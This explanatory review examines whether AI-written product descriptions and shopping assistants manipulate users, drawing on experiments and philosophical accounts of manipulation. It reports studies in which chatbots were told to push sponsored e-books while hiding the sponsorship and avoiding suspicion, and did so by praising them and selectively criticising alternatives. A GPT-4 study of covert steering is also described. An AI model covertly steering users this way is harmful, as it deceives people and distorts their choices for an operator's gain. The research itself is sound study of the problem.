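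A small average effect can still mean substantial harm to a few people. Suppose 1,000 shoppers each read one summary, and 20 of those summaries have turned a negative review into a positive one. If the result of the experiment holds, about six of those 20 shoppers will buy a product they would otherwise have refused, and the other 980 will be unaffected. The seller of a bad headset benefits from the full 31-point increase for as long as the mistaken summary stays on the page.

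The calculation also assumes that nobody has instructed the models to praise products. If a shop tells its model to mention only good points, the share of summaries that hide a bad verdict could rise from 2 per cent to nearly the share of products with bad reviews. The effect of favourable text on purchases across a whole shop therefore depends mainly on the shop's instructions to its model, which neither the flip rate nor the experiment accounts for.

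### Eighteen ways to fix the summaries

Alessa and colleagues also tried 18 methods of keeping models closer to the original text. According to UC San Diego, some methods worked for particular models in particular situations, but none worked for all models and situations, and some made the models less reliable in other ways.

According to the preprint, without any correction, Llama-3-8B changed the verdict in 14.5 per cent of its summaries of Amazon reviews and gave too much weight to the beginning in 7 per cent.

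| Method | Changed the verdict | Overweighted the beginning |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 14.5% | 7.0% |
| Tell the model to be unbiased and omit nothing | 15.2% | 22.9% |
| Summarise each third separately, then combine | 15.1% | 15.1% |
| Shuffle the sentences first | 21.2% | 11.5% |
| Adjust the randomness of word choice as the model writes | 13.8% | 15.5% |
| Make negative words less likely | 13.6% | 18.4% |

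The largest improvement in the first column is 0.9 percentage points, or nine reviews in a thousand, and every method made the second problem worse. Summarising each third separately made the summaries more similar to the review as a whole, as intended, but more than doubled the bias towards the beginning.

The method that best preserved the reviews' verdicts discourages the model from using negative words. This reduces the number of changed verdicts because the most common error was making positive reviews sound neutral. But it also discourages the model from mentioning complaints, such as one about a noisy street. A shop could adopt the method in good faith and see its overall error rate fall, yet end up with more favourable descriptions of its worst products.

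All of these methods treat a shift towards praise and a shift away from it as the same kind of error. Someone who wanted to protect shoppers from overselling would count the two separately, and might accept a few more negative summaries of good headsets to get fewer positive summaries of bad ones. The instruction to be unbiased is also very general. Telling a model to report the most serious complaint in every review might work better, but the table doesn't include that method.

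### Green coffee and green hotels

A description can also be made more favourable without hiding or misstating anything. *Nudging Sustainable Choices through LLM-Generated Recommendation Explanations* (Halimeh, Jannach and Müller, 2026) tested different ways of telling people that a product is good for the environment, in two experiments on instant coffee and hotel bookings with 529 participants in total. Participants first stated their preferences, and the system recommended only coffees or hotels that matched them. A language model then wrote an explanation for each recommendation in one of four ways. The lines in the table are invented examples, not texts from the experiments.

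| Content of the explanation | Illustration | Sustainable choices |
|---|---|---|
| Only the match with the user's preferences | "This hotel serves breakfast, as you asked." | The baseline |
| The match and a plain sustainability fact | "It heats its water with solar panels." | Essentially unchanged |
| The match and the fact framed as a benefit | "By staying here, you help to cut emissions from heating." | 69% |
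| The match and a social norm | "Most travellers choose a hotel with solar heating." | 67% |

Adding the fact alone made no real difference to what people chose, but framing it as a benefit or adding the social norm significantly raised the share of sustainable choices. The increase appeared for both coffee and hotels, and it remained after the researchers controlled for participants' age and other background characteristics, their knowledge of the product, how often they consumed it, and how much they cared about nature.

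This result is in some ways more interesting than the others because it shows that presentation affected choices among the same options, whereas experiments that changed only the tone mostly found no such effect. But these texts differ in more than tone. "You help to cut emissions" describes what the solar panels achieve, which some readers may not have considered, and presents the reader's own choice as the cause. The social norm adds a claim about other people. If true, the claim gives readers some information, though the popularity of solar heating is no evidence that they will sleep well. If a system writes the claim without checking what other guests choose, it is another invented fact.

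People's opinions of the text were again a poor guide to its influence. Participants thought better of explanations that included the plain fact, but the fact had little effect on their choices. The framing and the social norm changed the decision and also made it easier. A company that only asked users how much they liked its explanations would have missed the difference between informing users and influencing their choices.

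Halimeh and colleagues also found that participants were no less satisfied with their choices. The design made this likely, because all of the options matched the participant's stated preferences. Someone who wanted breakfast still got it after switching to the greener hotel. The experiments can't show whether the same framing would persuade a light sleeper to accept a hotel on a noisy street, or whether that guest would be satisfied after staying there.

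### Reasons that refer to the user

A recommender can also make an item more appealing by relating it to the reader. In an experiment by Feng and colleagues with 759 participants, explanations tied to the user's viewing history raised the intention to watch the recommendations. An explanation such as "You enjoyed two courtroom dramas, and this is another" tells readers why the film might suit them, as an effective explanation should, without having to praise the film.

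The same sentence can also mislead. Almost every film shares an actor, a setting, a decade or something else with one the user has enjoyed, and a language model can find that connection whether or not it predicts enjoyment. "You booked a hotel with breakfast last year" is true of our light sleeper but has no bearing on the noise. We can't tell from a rise in the intention to watch whether the sentence informed people or misled them, because they state the intention before they see the film.

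### Did people choose worse?

The four studies changed different things and measured acceptance in different ways, so their results can't be combined into a single estimate of how persuasive favourable text is. They also provide different evidence about harm.

| Study | What the researchers changed | How they measured acceptance | Evidence about harm to users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balog and colleagues | The mix of good and bad points | Choice of one film out of three, for an imagined free rental | An algorithm's prediction of which film the person would prefer |
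| Alessa and colleagues | An original review or a mistakenly positive summary | Stated willingness to buy | The original reviewer's opinion of the product |
| Halimeh and colleagues | The presentation of a sustainability fact | Choice among coffees or hotels that matched stated preferences | Satisfaction with the choice, which did not fall |
| Feng and colleagues | Whether the explanation referred to the user's viewing history | Stated intention to watch | None from the intention itself |

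In the shopping experiment, the harm is plausible but indirect. People wanted to buy products that at least one customer had found mediocre or bad, and offered slightly more money for them. If that customer was right, people would have regretted buying them. But one review is weak evidence, and some of the headsets may have been good.

The film experiment is the most useful here because the researchers predicted what each person would like before that person read anything. It bears on the third premise of the worry, that favourable text influences users regardless of whether the item suits them. If the text had mainly helped people recognise films they would enjoy, it should have helped the top film most and the bottom film hardly at all. Compared with balanced texts, favourable texts raised the top film's share by 9 points, the middle film's by 14 and the bottom film's by 6. The differences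 between these increases may be due to chance, but there is no clear sign that praise worked only for films that suited the user.

The predictions were not very accurate, however. Without any text, participants chose the film from the top third only 43 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent expected by chance. A person who chose the bottom film after reading four good points about it may have known something about their own taste that the predictions didn't reflect. Nobody watched the films, so we can't check whether participants would have enjoyed the higher-ranked ones more.

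Favourable text didn't make choices worse on the whole, either. When the praise went to the top film, the one the algorithms ranked best for that person, 49 per cent of people chose it. When the praise went to the middle or bottom film, 37 and 36 per cent respectively chose the top one. The average of the three is 41 per cent, almost the same as the 40 per cent with balanced texts. Praise assigned at random draws some people towards the top film and others away from it, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

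Criticism of the bottom film helped as much as praise did. When the bottom film had the unfavourable text, 50 per cent of participants chose the top film, the highest figure in the experiment. In the hotel example, a plain warning about the noise would similarly send light sleepers to a quieter hotel that they would rank higher. A system that never criticises anything cannot help people choose in this way, even if all of its praise is true.

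Real recommenders do not assign favourable descriptions at random. Favourable text should improve people's choices if it goes to the items that suit them best, as it did when the top film received it, but it will draw people away from those items if it goes instead to the items with the highest margins.

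## What happens when an assistant is told to promote certain products?

When a company tells a shopping assistant to promote certain products, the assistant can change a large share of its users' choices, and most users don't notice. In a large experiment with e-books, about a quarter of people chose a promoted book when a chatbot merely listed it first, and about three fifths did when the chatbot was told to sell it. The chatbot's sales talk was enthusiastic, but the clues suggest that people changed their minds mostly because it described the other books briefly and with reservations.

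### Two thousand readers choose an e-book

Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books. Each chose one book from a catalogue of 5,495 popular titles with an average price of $7.40, and expected to receive it. The researchers' software picked one in five of the displayed books at random and marked it as sponsored. Participants shopped in one of five ways:

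- **Search.** An ordinary search page showed ten results at a time, with the two sponsored books first.
- **Neutral chat.** A language model found five books for each request and displayed the sponsored one first, with the catalogue's own descriptions.
- **Persuasive chat.** The model wrote the descriptions itself, with instructions to push the sponsored book strongly and never to mention the sponsorship.
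- **Labelled chat.** The model pushed just as hard, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw the word "Sponsored" beside the promoted books.
- **Subtle chat.** The model had to push without arousing suspicion, and to keep its descriptions similar in length.

Participants in the chat conditions were also randomly assigned to talk to one of five models: Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2, DeepSeek v3.2, Qwen3 235b or Gemini 3 Pro. Afterwards, all participants said whether they had noticed any bias in the recommendations and, if so, towards which books. The last column of the table gives the average share of each participant's named books that were sponsored, counting participants who noticed no bias as zero.

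| Condition | Chose a sponsored book | Noticed any bias | Accuracy in naming sponsored books |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 22.4% | 11.7% | 2.9% |
| Neutral chat | 26.8% | 10.7% | 3.6% |
| Persuasive chat | 61.2% | 22.3% | 17.9% |
| Labelled chat | 55.5% | 39.9% | 35.1% |
| Subtle chat | 40.7% | 14.6% | 9.5% |

People choosing at random would have taken a sponsored book 20 per cent of the time. Search was not significantly above that, and neutral chat was not significantly above search. Talking to a chatbot and seeing the sponsored book first therefore made little difference. The instruction to persuade made a large one. If it never put anyone off a sponsored book, the share of other people it won over was

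(61.2 − 26.8)/(100 − 26.8) ≈ 0.47

or nearly half of those who would otherwise have chosen something else.

The software picked the sponsored books at random, so they can't have suited readers better than the rest, and the extra choices came from the model's efforts. This is stronger support than the film experiment, with its rough predictions of taste, gave for the third premise of the worry, that favourable text works in a way that doesn't depend on whether the item suits the user. But all five books matched the reader's request, so the experiment shows only that the model could move people between plausible options, not that it could get them to choose a book unlike what they asked for.

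Few people noticed the promotion, but those who did could usually identify the promoted books. In the persuasive chat, 80 per cent of the books they named were sponsored. In the search condition the figure was 24 per cent, close to chance, so some reports of bias were probably guesses. The subtle chat nearly doubled the share of sponsored choices compared with search, but people reported bias about as often in both (the difference could be chance).

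### What did the pleasant wording contribute?

In the experiment, the neutral chat used catalogue text, while the persuasive chat used text the model wrote. The 34-point difference between them therefore includes the effects of extra length, bigger claims, appeals to the reader's tastes and criticism of other books, as well as tone.

To separate these, Salvi and colleagues defined eleven tactics and had three newer language models look for them in every description, counting a tactic only when all three agreed. They then tested which tactics were associated with success across the 1,207 conversations in the three persuasion conditions. The table lists the main tactics, with asterisks marking statistically significant associations.

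| Tactic | Use in the persuasive chat | Link with choosing the sponsored book |
|---|---|---|
| Superlatives and emotional language | 96 points more often for sponsored books | −8.0 points |
| Tying the book to the user's stated tastes | 65 points more often for sponsored books | +11.8 points* |
| Praise from critics or readers that nobody can check | 43 points more often for sponsored books | +4.3 points |
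| Popularity as a reason to read | 33 points more often for sponsored books | −2.6 points |
| Caveats and warnings | 55 points more often for other books | +20.9 points* |
| Flat, minimal description | 42 points more often for other books | +18.9 points* |

The last column compares a conversation that treated all the books alike on a given tactic with one that used the tactic only in the sponsor's favour, holding the other tactics constant. The models rarely made claims that contradicted the catalogue (3 points more often for sponsored books), so they sold books largely without this kind of falsehood.

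On these figures, superlatives didn't make people more likely to choose a book. But nearly every conversation in the persuasive chat used superlatives for the sponsored book and none for the others. If we treat this contrast as either present or absent, it was missing from about 4 per cent of the 404 conversations, or 16. If ten of those 16 people chose the sponsored book, their rate would be 62 per cent, about the same as everyone else's, and superlatives would seem to have no effect. If seven did, the rate would be 44 per cent, and the effect would seem large. Three people's choices are too few to decide between these conclusions.

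Salvi and colleagues explain the missing link this way, and they are probably right, but the data still give some evidence about it. With all three persuasion conditions pooled, the 95 per cent interval for superlatives runs from −22 to +6.5 points, which makes a strong positive link unlikely in the conversations that did vary. Those conversations were unusual, though, because a model told to sell either held back or praised everything.

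The tactic also mixes tone with content. "An absolute masterpiece", one of the researchers' examples, makes a larger claim than "a good novel". LIWC-22, a program that scores texts by the kinds of words in them, measures tone more closely. By its scores, a more positive emotional tone in the sponsored descriptions had no detectable link with success. Even a 20-point lead on the program's 100-point scale went with a change in success of at most about 3 points in either direction. Length and confidence were significantly linked with success in the same analysis. Sponsored descriptions in the persuasive chat were 67 words longer on average, which corresponds to roughly 20 points of success, and sounded more confident, which corresponds to about 7.

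None of these links remained significant when Salvi and colleagues analyzed the tactics and style measures together and corrected for the number of tests, although caveats and flat descriptions came close. Long descriptions of one book and flat descriptions of the rest are nearly the same thing, so they are hard to tell apart in an analysis.

The links also don't show cause and effect, because the models' tactics depended on the conversation. Suppose a reader asks for a ghost story based on real encounters, and only the sponsored book fits. The model will point out that the other four are fiction, and the reader will choose the sponsored book because it is what they asked for. The analysis would count this as a success for caveats. The models may also use different tactics with hard-to-please readers than with easily pleased ones.

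The researchers' examples of caveats include a useful remark that a book takes a dystopian angle instead of describing personal encounters. In the film experiment, criticism of the worst-matched film helped people choose the best-matched one. The problem arises when only the unsponsored books receive criticism. An assistant could say that a quiet hotel's breakfast is rather basic, then give version C of the noisy hotel's description, which leaves out the street. Every sentence would be true, and a guest would have to compare the descriptions to see that only one hotel had been criticised.

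The subtle chat provides some experimental support for this reading. The instruction to avoid suspicion reduced the gap in length from 67 words to 29, the gap in caveats from 55 points to 38, and the gap in flat descriptions from 42 points to 8. Sponsored choices also fell by 20.5 points compared with the persuasive chat. A statistical breakdown attributes more than nine tenths of that fall to the measured tactics and style together. But the instruction changed many things at once, and the breakdown relies on the same uncertain links, so it can't show which change mattered.

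### Does a label help?

Telling people which products are sponsored may give them modest protection, but in the book experiment it clearly didn't bring sponsored choices back down to the level of the neutral chat. A warning and a label together lowered the share of sponsored choices by 5.7 percentage points, which wasn't statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from a fall of 15 points to a rise of 4.

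Timing weakens the comparison. Salvi and colleagues ran the search, neutral and persuasive conditions from 19 to 26 January 2026, and the labelled and subtle ones from 9 to 11 February. They assigned people to conditions at random within each wave, but not across the two waves. People who signed up in February may have been easier or harder to persuade, which could hide or exaggerate the effect of the label. This could also distort the 20.5-point difference between persuasive and subtle chat. The 14.8-point difference between labelled and subtle chat is more reliable because both conditions ran in February.

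It is also odd that 60 per cent of people who read a warning and were shown the labels reported no bias. They may have overlooked the labels, but the question was about bias, and someone who saw an honest label might reasonably answer no. The 35 per cent accuracy in this condition therefore probably understates how many people knew which books were sponsored.

An earlier study, *GenAI Advertising* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2024), gives better evidence that people miss labels. Its 179 participants used a chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting a cover letter. For some of them, the chatbot worked products into its replies, 7.9 times per conversation on average. Some of those participants were also given a small "Sponsored" link at the bottom right of each reply that contained an advert. About half of the people given the link said they hadn't noticed it, and only a handful clicked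 on it. Most people who received adverts noticed brand names, but many didn't recognise them as advertising; one thought the chatbot "was just giving suggestions".

Participants rated replies with unlabelled adverts as more credible and helpful than replies without adverts. When the adverts were labelled, they trusted the chatbot less, found it more intrusive and were less inclined to follow its suggestions. When asked directly about the practice, people called it manipulative. Tang and colleagues measured opinions, not purchases. Together, the two studies suggest that a label may damage an assistant's reputation more than it changes what people pick.

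A label can also fail with people who read it, because "Sponsored" discloses the payment but not that the model gave the other four books a line each and found fault with them. Some readers may see the label, not mind, and take the book anyway, and they aren't obviously victims. In a PSE Consulting survey of 4,250 consumers, reported in ASD Market Week's *AI Shopping's Two-Tier Future* (2026), 43 per cent said they would use a free assistant even if advertising influenced its recommendations.

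### Were the persuaded readers worse off?

Salvi and colleagues tested whether participants really wanted the books they had picked. After choosing, each person could keep the book or take $1 instead. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and what the experiment was about, and offered the same choice again.

| Condition | Kept the book, before the explanation | Kept the book, after | Change in points |
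|---|---|---|---|
| Search | 33.1% | 31.8% | −1.2 |
| Neutral chat | 30.3% | 27.0% | −3.2 |
| Persuasive chat | 37.6% | 32.4% | −5.2 |
| Labelled chat | 38.8% | 33.8% | −5.0 |
| Subtle chat | 38.2% | 33.0% | −5.2 |

Before the explanation, the conditions did not differ significantly. Participants were also about equally confident across conditions that their book was a good fit. Salvi and colleagues conclude that the models produced "genuine conviction", because people pushed into a choice they didn't want should have readily taken the money.

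This doesn't show that the persuasion was harmless. Someone who has just read that a book is a masterpiece written for people exactly like them will value it more, whether or not it is any good. The offer of a dollar measures how well the model sold the book, and only reading it would reveal whether the description was fair. Nobody had read the books yet. (Nor did the researchers send them out in the end. For logistical reasons that arose after the data collection, they paid participants the price of their book.)

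The rates also combine people who took a sponsored book with people who resisted, 39 per cent of those in the persuasive chat. The stakes were small. About two thirds of participants preferred $1 to a book that cost more than $7 on average, and in a pilot nearly everyone took the cash when the offer was $2. People who care this little about the outcome are easy to redirect and lose little when they are.

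The second offer, made after people learned about the sponsorship, is more informative. Of the about 152 people in the persuasive chat who had kept their book, 26 now gave it up, or roughly one in six. After search, 10 of 133 did, or one in thirteen. So most people stood by their choice, but some would have wanted to know about the sponsorship when they made it. The drop was as large in the labelled chat, where people had in theory known about the sponsorship all along. The explanation they were given also presented the experiment as a study of manipulation, which may have made some people feel they ought to object.

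### How far does the result carry?

Participants had to choose a book to finish the task, whereas a shopper can close the page without choosing anything. The experiment therefore shows that a model can redirect people who are going to choose something anyway. It is weaker evidence on whether a model can get people to accept a recommendation when they would otherwise take nothing. The offer of a dollar comes closest to testing that, and there the persuasive chat was only 4.6 points ahead of search, which could be chance.

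Other features of the experiment probably made persuasion easier than it would be in a shop. Salvi and colleagues asked participants not to look the books up elsewhere, so they couldn't read independent reviews. The books cost them nothing, so they had little reason to weigh the descriptions carefully. The instructions for the persuasive and subtle chats also told the models that participants had consented to deception, which may have made the models more likely to comply. A real shop, though, could promote products that fit the customer instead of random ones, and build trust over many visits. The experiment covered a single session, so it can't show whether regular customers would grow more trusting or more wary.

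The researchers found no significant differences between the models, but with about 80 people per model in each condition, they could easily have missed real ones. In the persuasive chat, the share of sponsored choices ranged from 48 per cent with GPT-5.2 to 68 per cent with Claude Opus 4.5.

An older experiment found a similar pattern with a weaker model and a different task. In *Experimental Evidence That Conversational Artificial Intelligence Can Steer Consumer Behavior Without Detection* (Werner, Soraperra and colleagues, 2024), participants discussed two products with GPT-4 and then made a hypothetical purchase. The model had instructions to steer them subtly towards one product and not to lie. About 36 per cent of people would have chosen the other product if the model had steered them towards it, and participants found a product 19 per cent more attractive when the model favoured it.

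That 36 per cent is the gap between two groups that the model pushed in opposite directions, so it isn't directly comparable with the 34-point rise in the book experiment. If the push works equally well both ways, each group moved only about 18 points from where a neutral conversation would have left it.

In this simpler setting, 61 per cent noticed the steering, and it had a smaller but still significant effect on them. People who notice may differ from people who don't, so this can't show what effect noticing has. But it fits the result for labels, since in both experiments many people went along with steering they knew about. Even though the model was banned from lying, it could steer people by choosing which true things to emphasise, as in version C.

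### Assistants in use in late 2026

These experiments show what a model can do when instructed to sell, but not whether deployed assistants have such instructions. OpenAI has a public rule against them for ChatGPT, the most prominent assistant. In January 2026, it announced that it would test adverts in ChatGPT. According to PPC Land's *OpenAI finally pulls trigger on ChatGPT ads after monthslong delay*, one of its five principles is "answer independence", which means that adverts don't influence ChatGPT's answers. The adverts appear below the answer, labelled "Sponsored". BestMediaInfo's *OpenAI tests ChatGPT ads with guardrails, brands get sponsored slots below answers* reports that OpenAI selects them by the topic of the conversation and the user's past chats and responses to adverts. Search Engine Journal adds that OpenAI doesn't show adverts in conversations about health, mental health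 or politics, or to accounts it identifies as belonging to under-18s.

If OpenAI keeps to this rule, ChatGPT can't do what the models in the book experiment did, because they did all their persuading in the answer itself. In a March 2026 update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, OpenAI reported that the adverts had no effect on its measures of consumer trust and that few users dismissed them. These are a seller's figures about its own product, and a low dismissal rate could also mean that people ignore the adverts or don't recognise them. In May, OpenAI announced plans to extend the test to five more countries, including the United Kingdom and Japan.

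The Pixel Envy post *Ads in Artificial Intelligence* objects that a grey background and a small label barely separate an advert from an answer, and notes that Google gradually removed the coloured background from its adverts. It also points out that OpenAI now has something besides helpfulness to optimise for. Users would struggle to notice if OpenAI broke the rule, since fewer than a quarter of readers in the persuasive chat noticed any bias. The rule also binds only OpenAI. An online shop that runs its own assistant earns money from the products themselves, so it has a motive to favour some of them even if it sells no adverts.

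Evidence on what people do after a real assistant recommends something comes mostly from companies with a commercial interest in the results. Iannelli and Ai, who wrote *Straight to the Product* (2026), work for Scrunch AI, which sells services to brands that want to appear in AI answers. They linked people's conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Perplexity and Grok to the same people's visits to twenty large online retailers. Of every 100 answers that named a specific product at a shop, 2.07 led to a visit to that product's page within a day. In earlier weeks, the same people had visited such pages 0.02 times per 100 answers.

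That is a hundredfold increase, but still a 98 per cent failure rate. Iannelli and Ai recorded visits rather than purchases, did not disclose the size of their panel, and couldn't randomise what the assistants recommended. They did find that people visited a product recommended in their own answer much more often than one from a similar answer given to someone else. Once at the shop, people also kept browsing, and looked at more than one product somewhat more often than usual. Real shoppers can therefore check a recommendation against something else, which the readers in the book experiment couldn't do.

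We can learn even less about persuasion from conversation logs alone. *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 67 purchase conversations from the database of the company Aiso. Users wrote more about the purchase after the assistant's advice in only 18 of them, so we can't tell from the logs who went on to buy. The assistants offered options, places to buy or preferences in 52 conversations, and never told the user to drop or postpone the purchase. The sample is small and old (2023 to 2025), but an assistant that never advises against buying leans towards acceptance even if it favours no particular product.

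The widely reported figure that consumers reject about six in ten products suggested by AI shopping assistants is weak evidence that shoppers resist. The summary of *AI is changing how consumers shop, but bad recommendations could cost brands* (Broderick, 2026), a story for the American broadcaster Scripps News, gives the figure but credits only "new research", without naming who did it or defining a rejection. The definition matters because assistants usually suggest several products at once. Every reader in the book experiment who saw five books and chose one rejected 80 per cent of the suggestions, including those who chose the book the model was promoting.

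Shoppers' own accounts also suggest that they decide for themselves. In Gartner's *Survey Finds Consumers Want AI Shopping Help, But Not AI Purchase Decisions* (2026), at most 11 per cent of 322 Americans were willing to let AI make the decision, even for cheap household goods. TechRound's *AI shopping consumers trust known brands* reports that only 14 per cent of consumers in PSE Consulting's research said they followed the assistant's top recommendation. But people can't report an influence they haven't noticed, and most of the readers in the persuasive chat would presumably have said they chose the book themselves.

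Shoppers seem more willing to admit that an assistant has put them off a product. EMARKETER's *Brands risk losing shoppers when AI questions product credibility* summarises a survey by Envision Horizons in which 51 per cent of people who shop with AI had decided against a product because an assistant raised concerns about it. Many of those warnings may have been justified and useful. But if an assistant's criticism influences shoppers that much, a shop could promote its favourite product by having the assistant criticise the alternatives, whether or not the tone is pleasant.

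## What separates manipulation from legitimate persuasion?

Philosophers do not agree on a definition of manipulation, but nearly all of their definitions count a description as manipulative if it calls a noisy street quiet, and most do if it deliberately omits the noise. They disagree about a warm description that gives all the facts, and about persuasion that people recognise as persuasion. Whether the warm description is manipulative usually depends on something readers can't see in the text, such as why the company chose the wording.

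Manipulation lies somewhere between rational persuasion, which offers reasons and leaves the person to weigh them, and coercion, which removes every acceptable alternative, as a threat does. But some influence is none of these. A candidate who wears a suit to a job interview gives the interviewer hardly any evidence about their work, yet few people would call the suit manipulative. A definition of manipulation therefore has to do more than rule out rational persuasion and coercion.

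### Influence that people don't notice

*Online Manipulation* (Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum, 2019) distinguishes manipulation from legitimate persuasion by whether the influence is hidden. On this account, a manipulator influences someone's decision without that person's awareness and intends the influence to stay hidden.

Susser and colleagues illustrate this with a person who loves martinis but ought not to drink. Some friends, who want company, put fine martinis in front of this person. Other friends, who know that the person worries about gaining weight, quietly share articles about the calories in alcohol, and the person decides to stay sober. Susser and colleagues hold that only the friends who share the articles are manipulators, even though they bring about the better decision. The person can see what the friends with the martinis are doing and resist it, but doesn't know that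 the other friends shared the articles as part of a plan.

An influence can be open even if people don't know the psychology behind it. Smokers who see a frightening picture on a cigarette packet understand roughly why it is there. The same picture would be manipulative if the alcohol industry had bribed officials to print it in order to turn smokers into drinkers. The e-book chatbot that pushed sponsored titles without mentioning the sponsorship fits this definition well, because readers had reason to think it was only helping them choose.

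Nagging and guilt trips are the standard counterexamples to the view that manipulation must be hidden. People usually notice both, yet most of us would call at least some of them manipulative. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (Klenk, 2024) gives another example, in which an estate agent fills a house with the smell of freshly baked cookies. Buyers may know exactly what the agent is doing and still like the house more because of the smell.

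Susser and colleagues answer that people who know about an influence and can't resist it are coerced, while those who could resist it and don't have merely acted on bad reasons. This answer is consistent, but it implies that a company can stop manipulating its customers by announcing what it does, even if the announcement changes nobody's choice. Klenk also objects that the definition puts part of the burden on customers, who have to learn to spot the tricks.

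### Influence that goes around reason

*Fifty Shades of Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2016) gives a different definition, under which a statement is manipulative if it does not sufficiently engage people's capacity for reflective choice. Subliminal advertising would be the clearest case if it worked as films portray it, because people would have nothing to reflect on. Hiding crucial information and burying key terms in fine print are more ordinary cases, which Sunstein mentions in *These Are the Silent Manipulations Most People Don't Notice*.

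Susser and colleagues point out that the word "sufficiently" in the definition calls for a value judgment, which causes trouble when manipulation is justified. Sunstein accepts that someone might rightly manipulate a kidnapper to save the victim. But if the rescuer acted rightly, they presumably engaged the kidnapper's reflection as much as the situation required. That engagement was sufficient, so by the definition the rescuer did not manipulate the kidnapper.

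It is also unclear how much reflection a recommendation should invite. Choosing a film hardly calls for any. Barnhill (2016), in a reply to Sunstein, discusses responses that are properly non-deliberative. Enjoying a photograph of a beach seems to be one of them, since a holiday is meant to be enjoyed.

One way to avoid the word "sufficiently" is to define manipulation as any influence that doesn't work through conscious reasoning. Kong's doctoral research plan, *Persuasion and Safety in the Era of Generative AI* (2025), comes close by linking manipulation to fast, automatic thinking and rational persuasion to slow, deliberate thinking.

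This stricter definition gives the wrong answers in the hotel example. If the friendly greeting in version B increases bookings, it probably does so through mood, so it counts as manipulation. The lie in version D doesn't count, because its readers reason soundly from a false statement. The definition also covers a great deal of harmless influence. Klenk notes that people accept much of what others tell them on trust, without deliberating, and a traveller who believes a friend about the museum's opening hours hasn't been manipulated.

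Some philosophers conclude that a manipulator uses people's reasoning instead of avoiding it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) attributes to Massimo Renzo the view that manipulation exploits a person's ability to act on reasons to make them respond to those reasons badly. This view fits the false "quiet street" much better. It doesn't specify what responding badly consists of, which accounts of manipulation as trickery try to explain.

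### Getting someone to make a mistake

In *Manipulative Actions*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, Noggle (1996) argues that beliefs, desires and emotions each have an ideal, and that a manipulator tries to make someone fall short of it. Beliefs should be true, desires should be for things the person has reason to want, and emotions should suit the situation, with attention on what matters most for the choice.

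Shakespeare's Iago fits this account. He gives Othello false beliefs, unwarranted suspicions and a jealousy that Desdemona's conduct doesn't justify. The account also fits the hotel descriptions, since version D creates a false belief and version C directs attention to the breakfast and away from the street. It is especially useful for judging a warm text because, under it, an appeal to emotion is manipulative only if the emotion is unsuitable.

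Philosophers disagree about which ideals determine whether influence is manipulative. In Noggle's original version, they are the manipulator's own, so manipulators try to induce what they regard as a mistake. Others look to the facts or to the target's real interests. Suppose a hotel owner sincerely believes that a noisy street is quiet and writes "quiet street" in the listing. On Noggle's version, the owner is wrong but isn't manipulating anyone, while on a factual standard the owner might be manipulating guests despite acting in good faith. The choice of standard matters even more for a language model, which may have no belief about the noise.

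Pressure is the main counterexample to the view that manipulation is trickery. A guest who gives in because an assistant has suggested the same hotel six times may have no false beliefs about the hotel. In his more recent version of the view, Noggle counts giving in against one's better judgment as another kind of mistake. That covers the guest only if he gives in against his better judgment, and some guests may sensibly decide that arguing isn't worth it.

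### Not caring whether the reasons are good

Klenk defines manipulation by how the influencer chooses a method, not by its effect on the target. Influence is manipulative, on this account, when the influencer aims at some result but doesn't choose the method in order to show people good reasons. The manipulator uses whatever works and need not want to deceive anyone. Klenk argues that a company uses a recommender system manipulatively when it sets the system to display whatever holds people's attention, rather than to give them reasons for choosing.

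The account's strongest example is automated testing. A company shows visitors two versions of a web page, and the software keeps whichever sells more. If the winning page makes it hard to cancel a subscription, the company didn't plan to trick customers, but it was indifferent to how it made the sales. Noggle's original account has trouble with this case because no one intended to cause a mistake.

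A problem arises if the plain facts in version A sell more rooms than any other text and the booking site keeps version A for that reason alone. On a literal reading, the site is then manipulating guests with an accurate, neutral description. Klenk acknowledges a similar risk, that generative AI systems might all count as manipulative by definition, which would make the term useless for telling good uses from bad.

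As an initial idea for applying the criterion, Klenk suggests comparing the system's text with what it would have produced if the aim had been to give this user good reasons. For version A, the two texts would be the same. In version C, an honest writer would have mentioned the noise, and in version B might well have kept the greeting.

### Playing on a weakness

A manipulator may also exploit some weakness in the person. The Stanford Encyclopedia traces one version of this idea to Joel Rudinow, who in 1978 defined manipulation as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. Susser and colleagues cite a 2017 Australian newspaper report on a leaked Facebook document, according to which advertisers could reach teenagers at moments when they felt "worthless" or "insecure". Facebook called the report misleading and denied offering tools for this purpose. A travel assistant would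 do something similar if it became especially affectionate whenever it inferred that a user was lonely, and then recommended an expensive hotel.

Whether the definition works depends on what counts as a weakness. If only unusual conditions such as grief or addiction count, it misses an alert, experienced traveller who believes the lie about the quiet street. If ordinary mental shortcuts and incomplete information count, nearly everything exploits a weakness. For example, a cafeteria that puts fruit at eye level takes advantage of customers' habit of reaching for what is closest. Susser and colleagues use the idea more convincingly. They treat weaknesses as a means of manipulation, and argue that an influence is more worrying the more closely it targets a particular person's weaknesses.

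### When is warmth fitting?

Emotions can respond to what things are really like, and people who ignore theirs may choose badly, so a warm description is not suspect merely because it appeals to emotion. In *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI*, a study led by researchers at Google DeepMind, El-Sayed, Akbulut and colleagues (2024) argue in their discussion of rational persuasion that rational thought takes relevant emotions into account. Moral argument also relies on emotion. Someone who asks "How would you feel if someone did that to you?" wants the listener to imagine a feeling, and it would be strange to call every use of that question manipulative.

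Removing everything that might arouse a feeling would make a description less informative, especially for a hotel, since people pay for a holiday largely because of how they expect to feel on it. A guest who is pleased to read that the breakfast room overlooks the harbour has learned something that "breakfast: yes" doesn't convey.

The best argument on the other side is that warm text can distract readers from drawbacks. A guest's pleasure at the thought of breakfast may be entirely justified and still leave too little thought for the street. On Noggle's account, that is a fault even if all the guest's beliefs and emotions are appropriate. The film experiment by Balog and colleagues gives this argument some support, because criticism had little effect in flowing prose, though the experiment didn't vary warmth. The argument is a reason to state the drawback where readers will notice it, perhaps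 in its own sentence, but not to ban warm texts.

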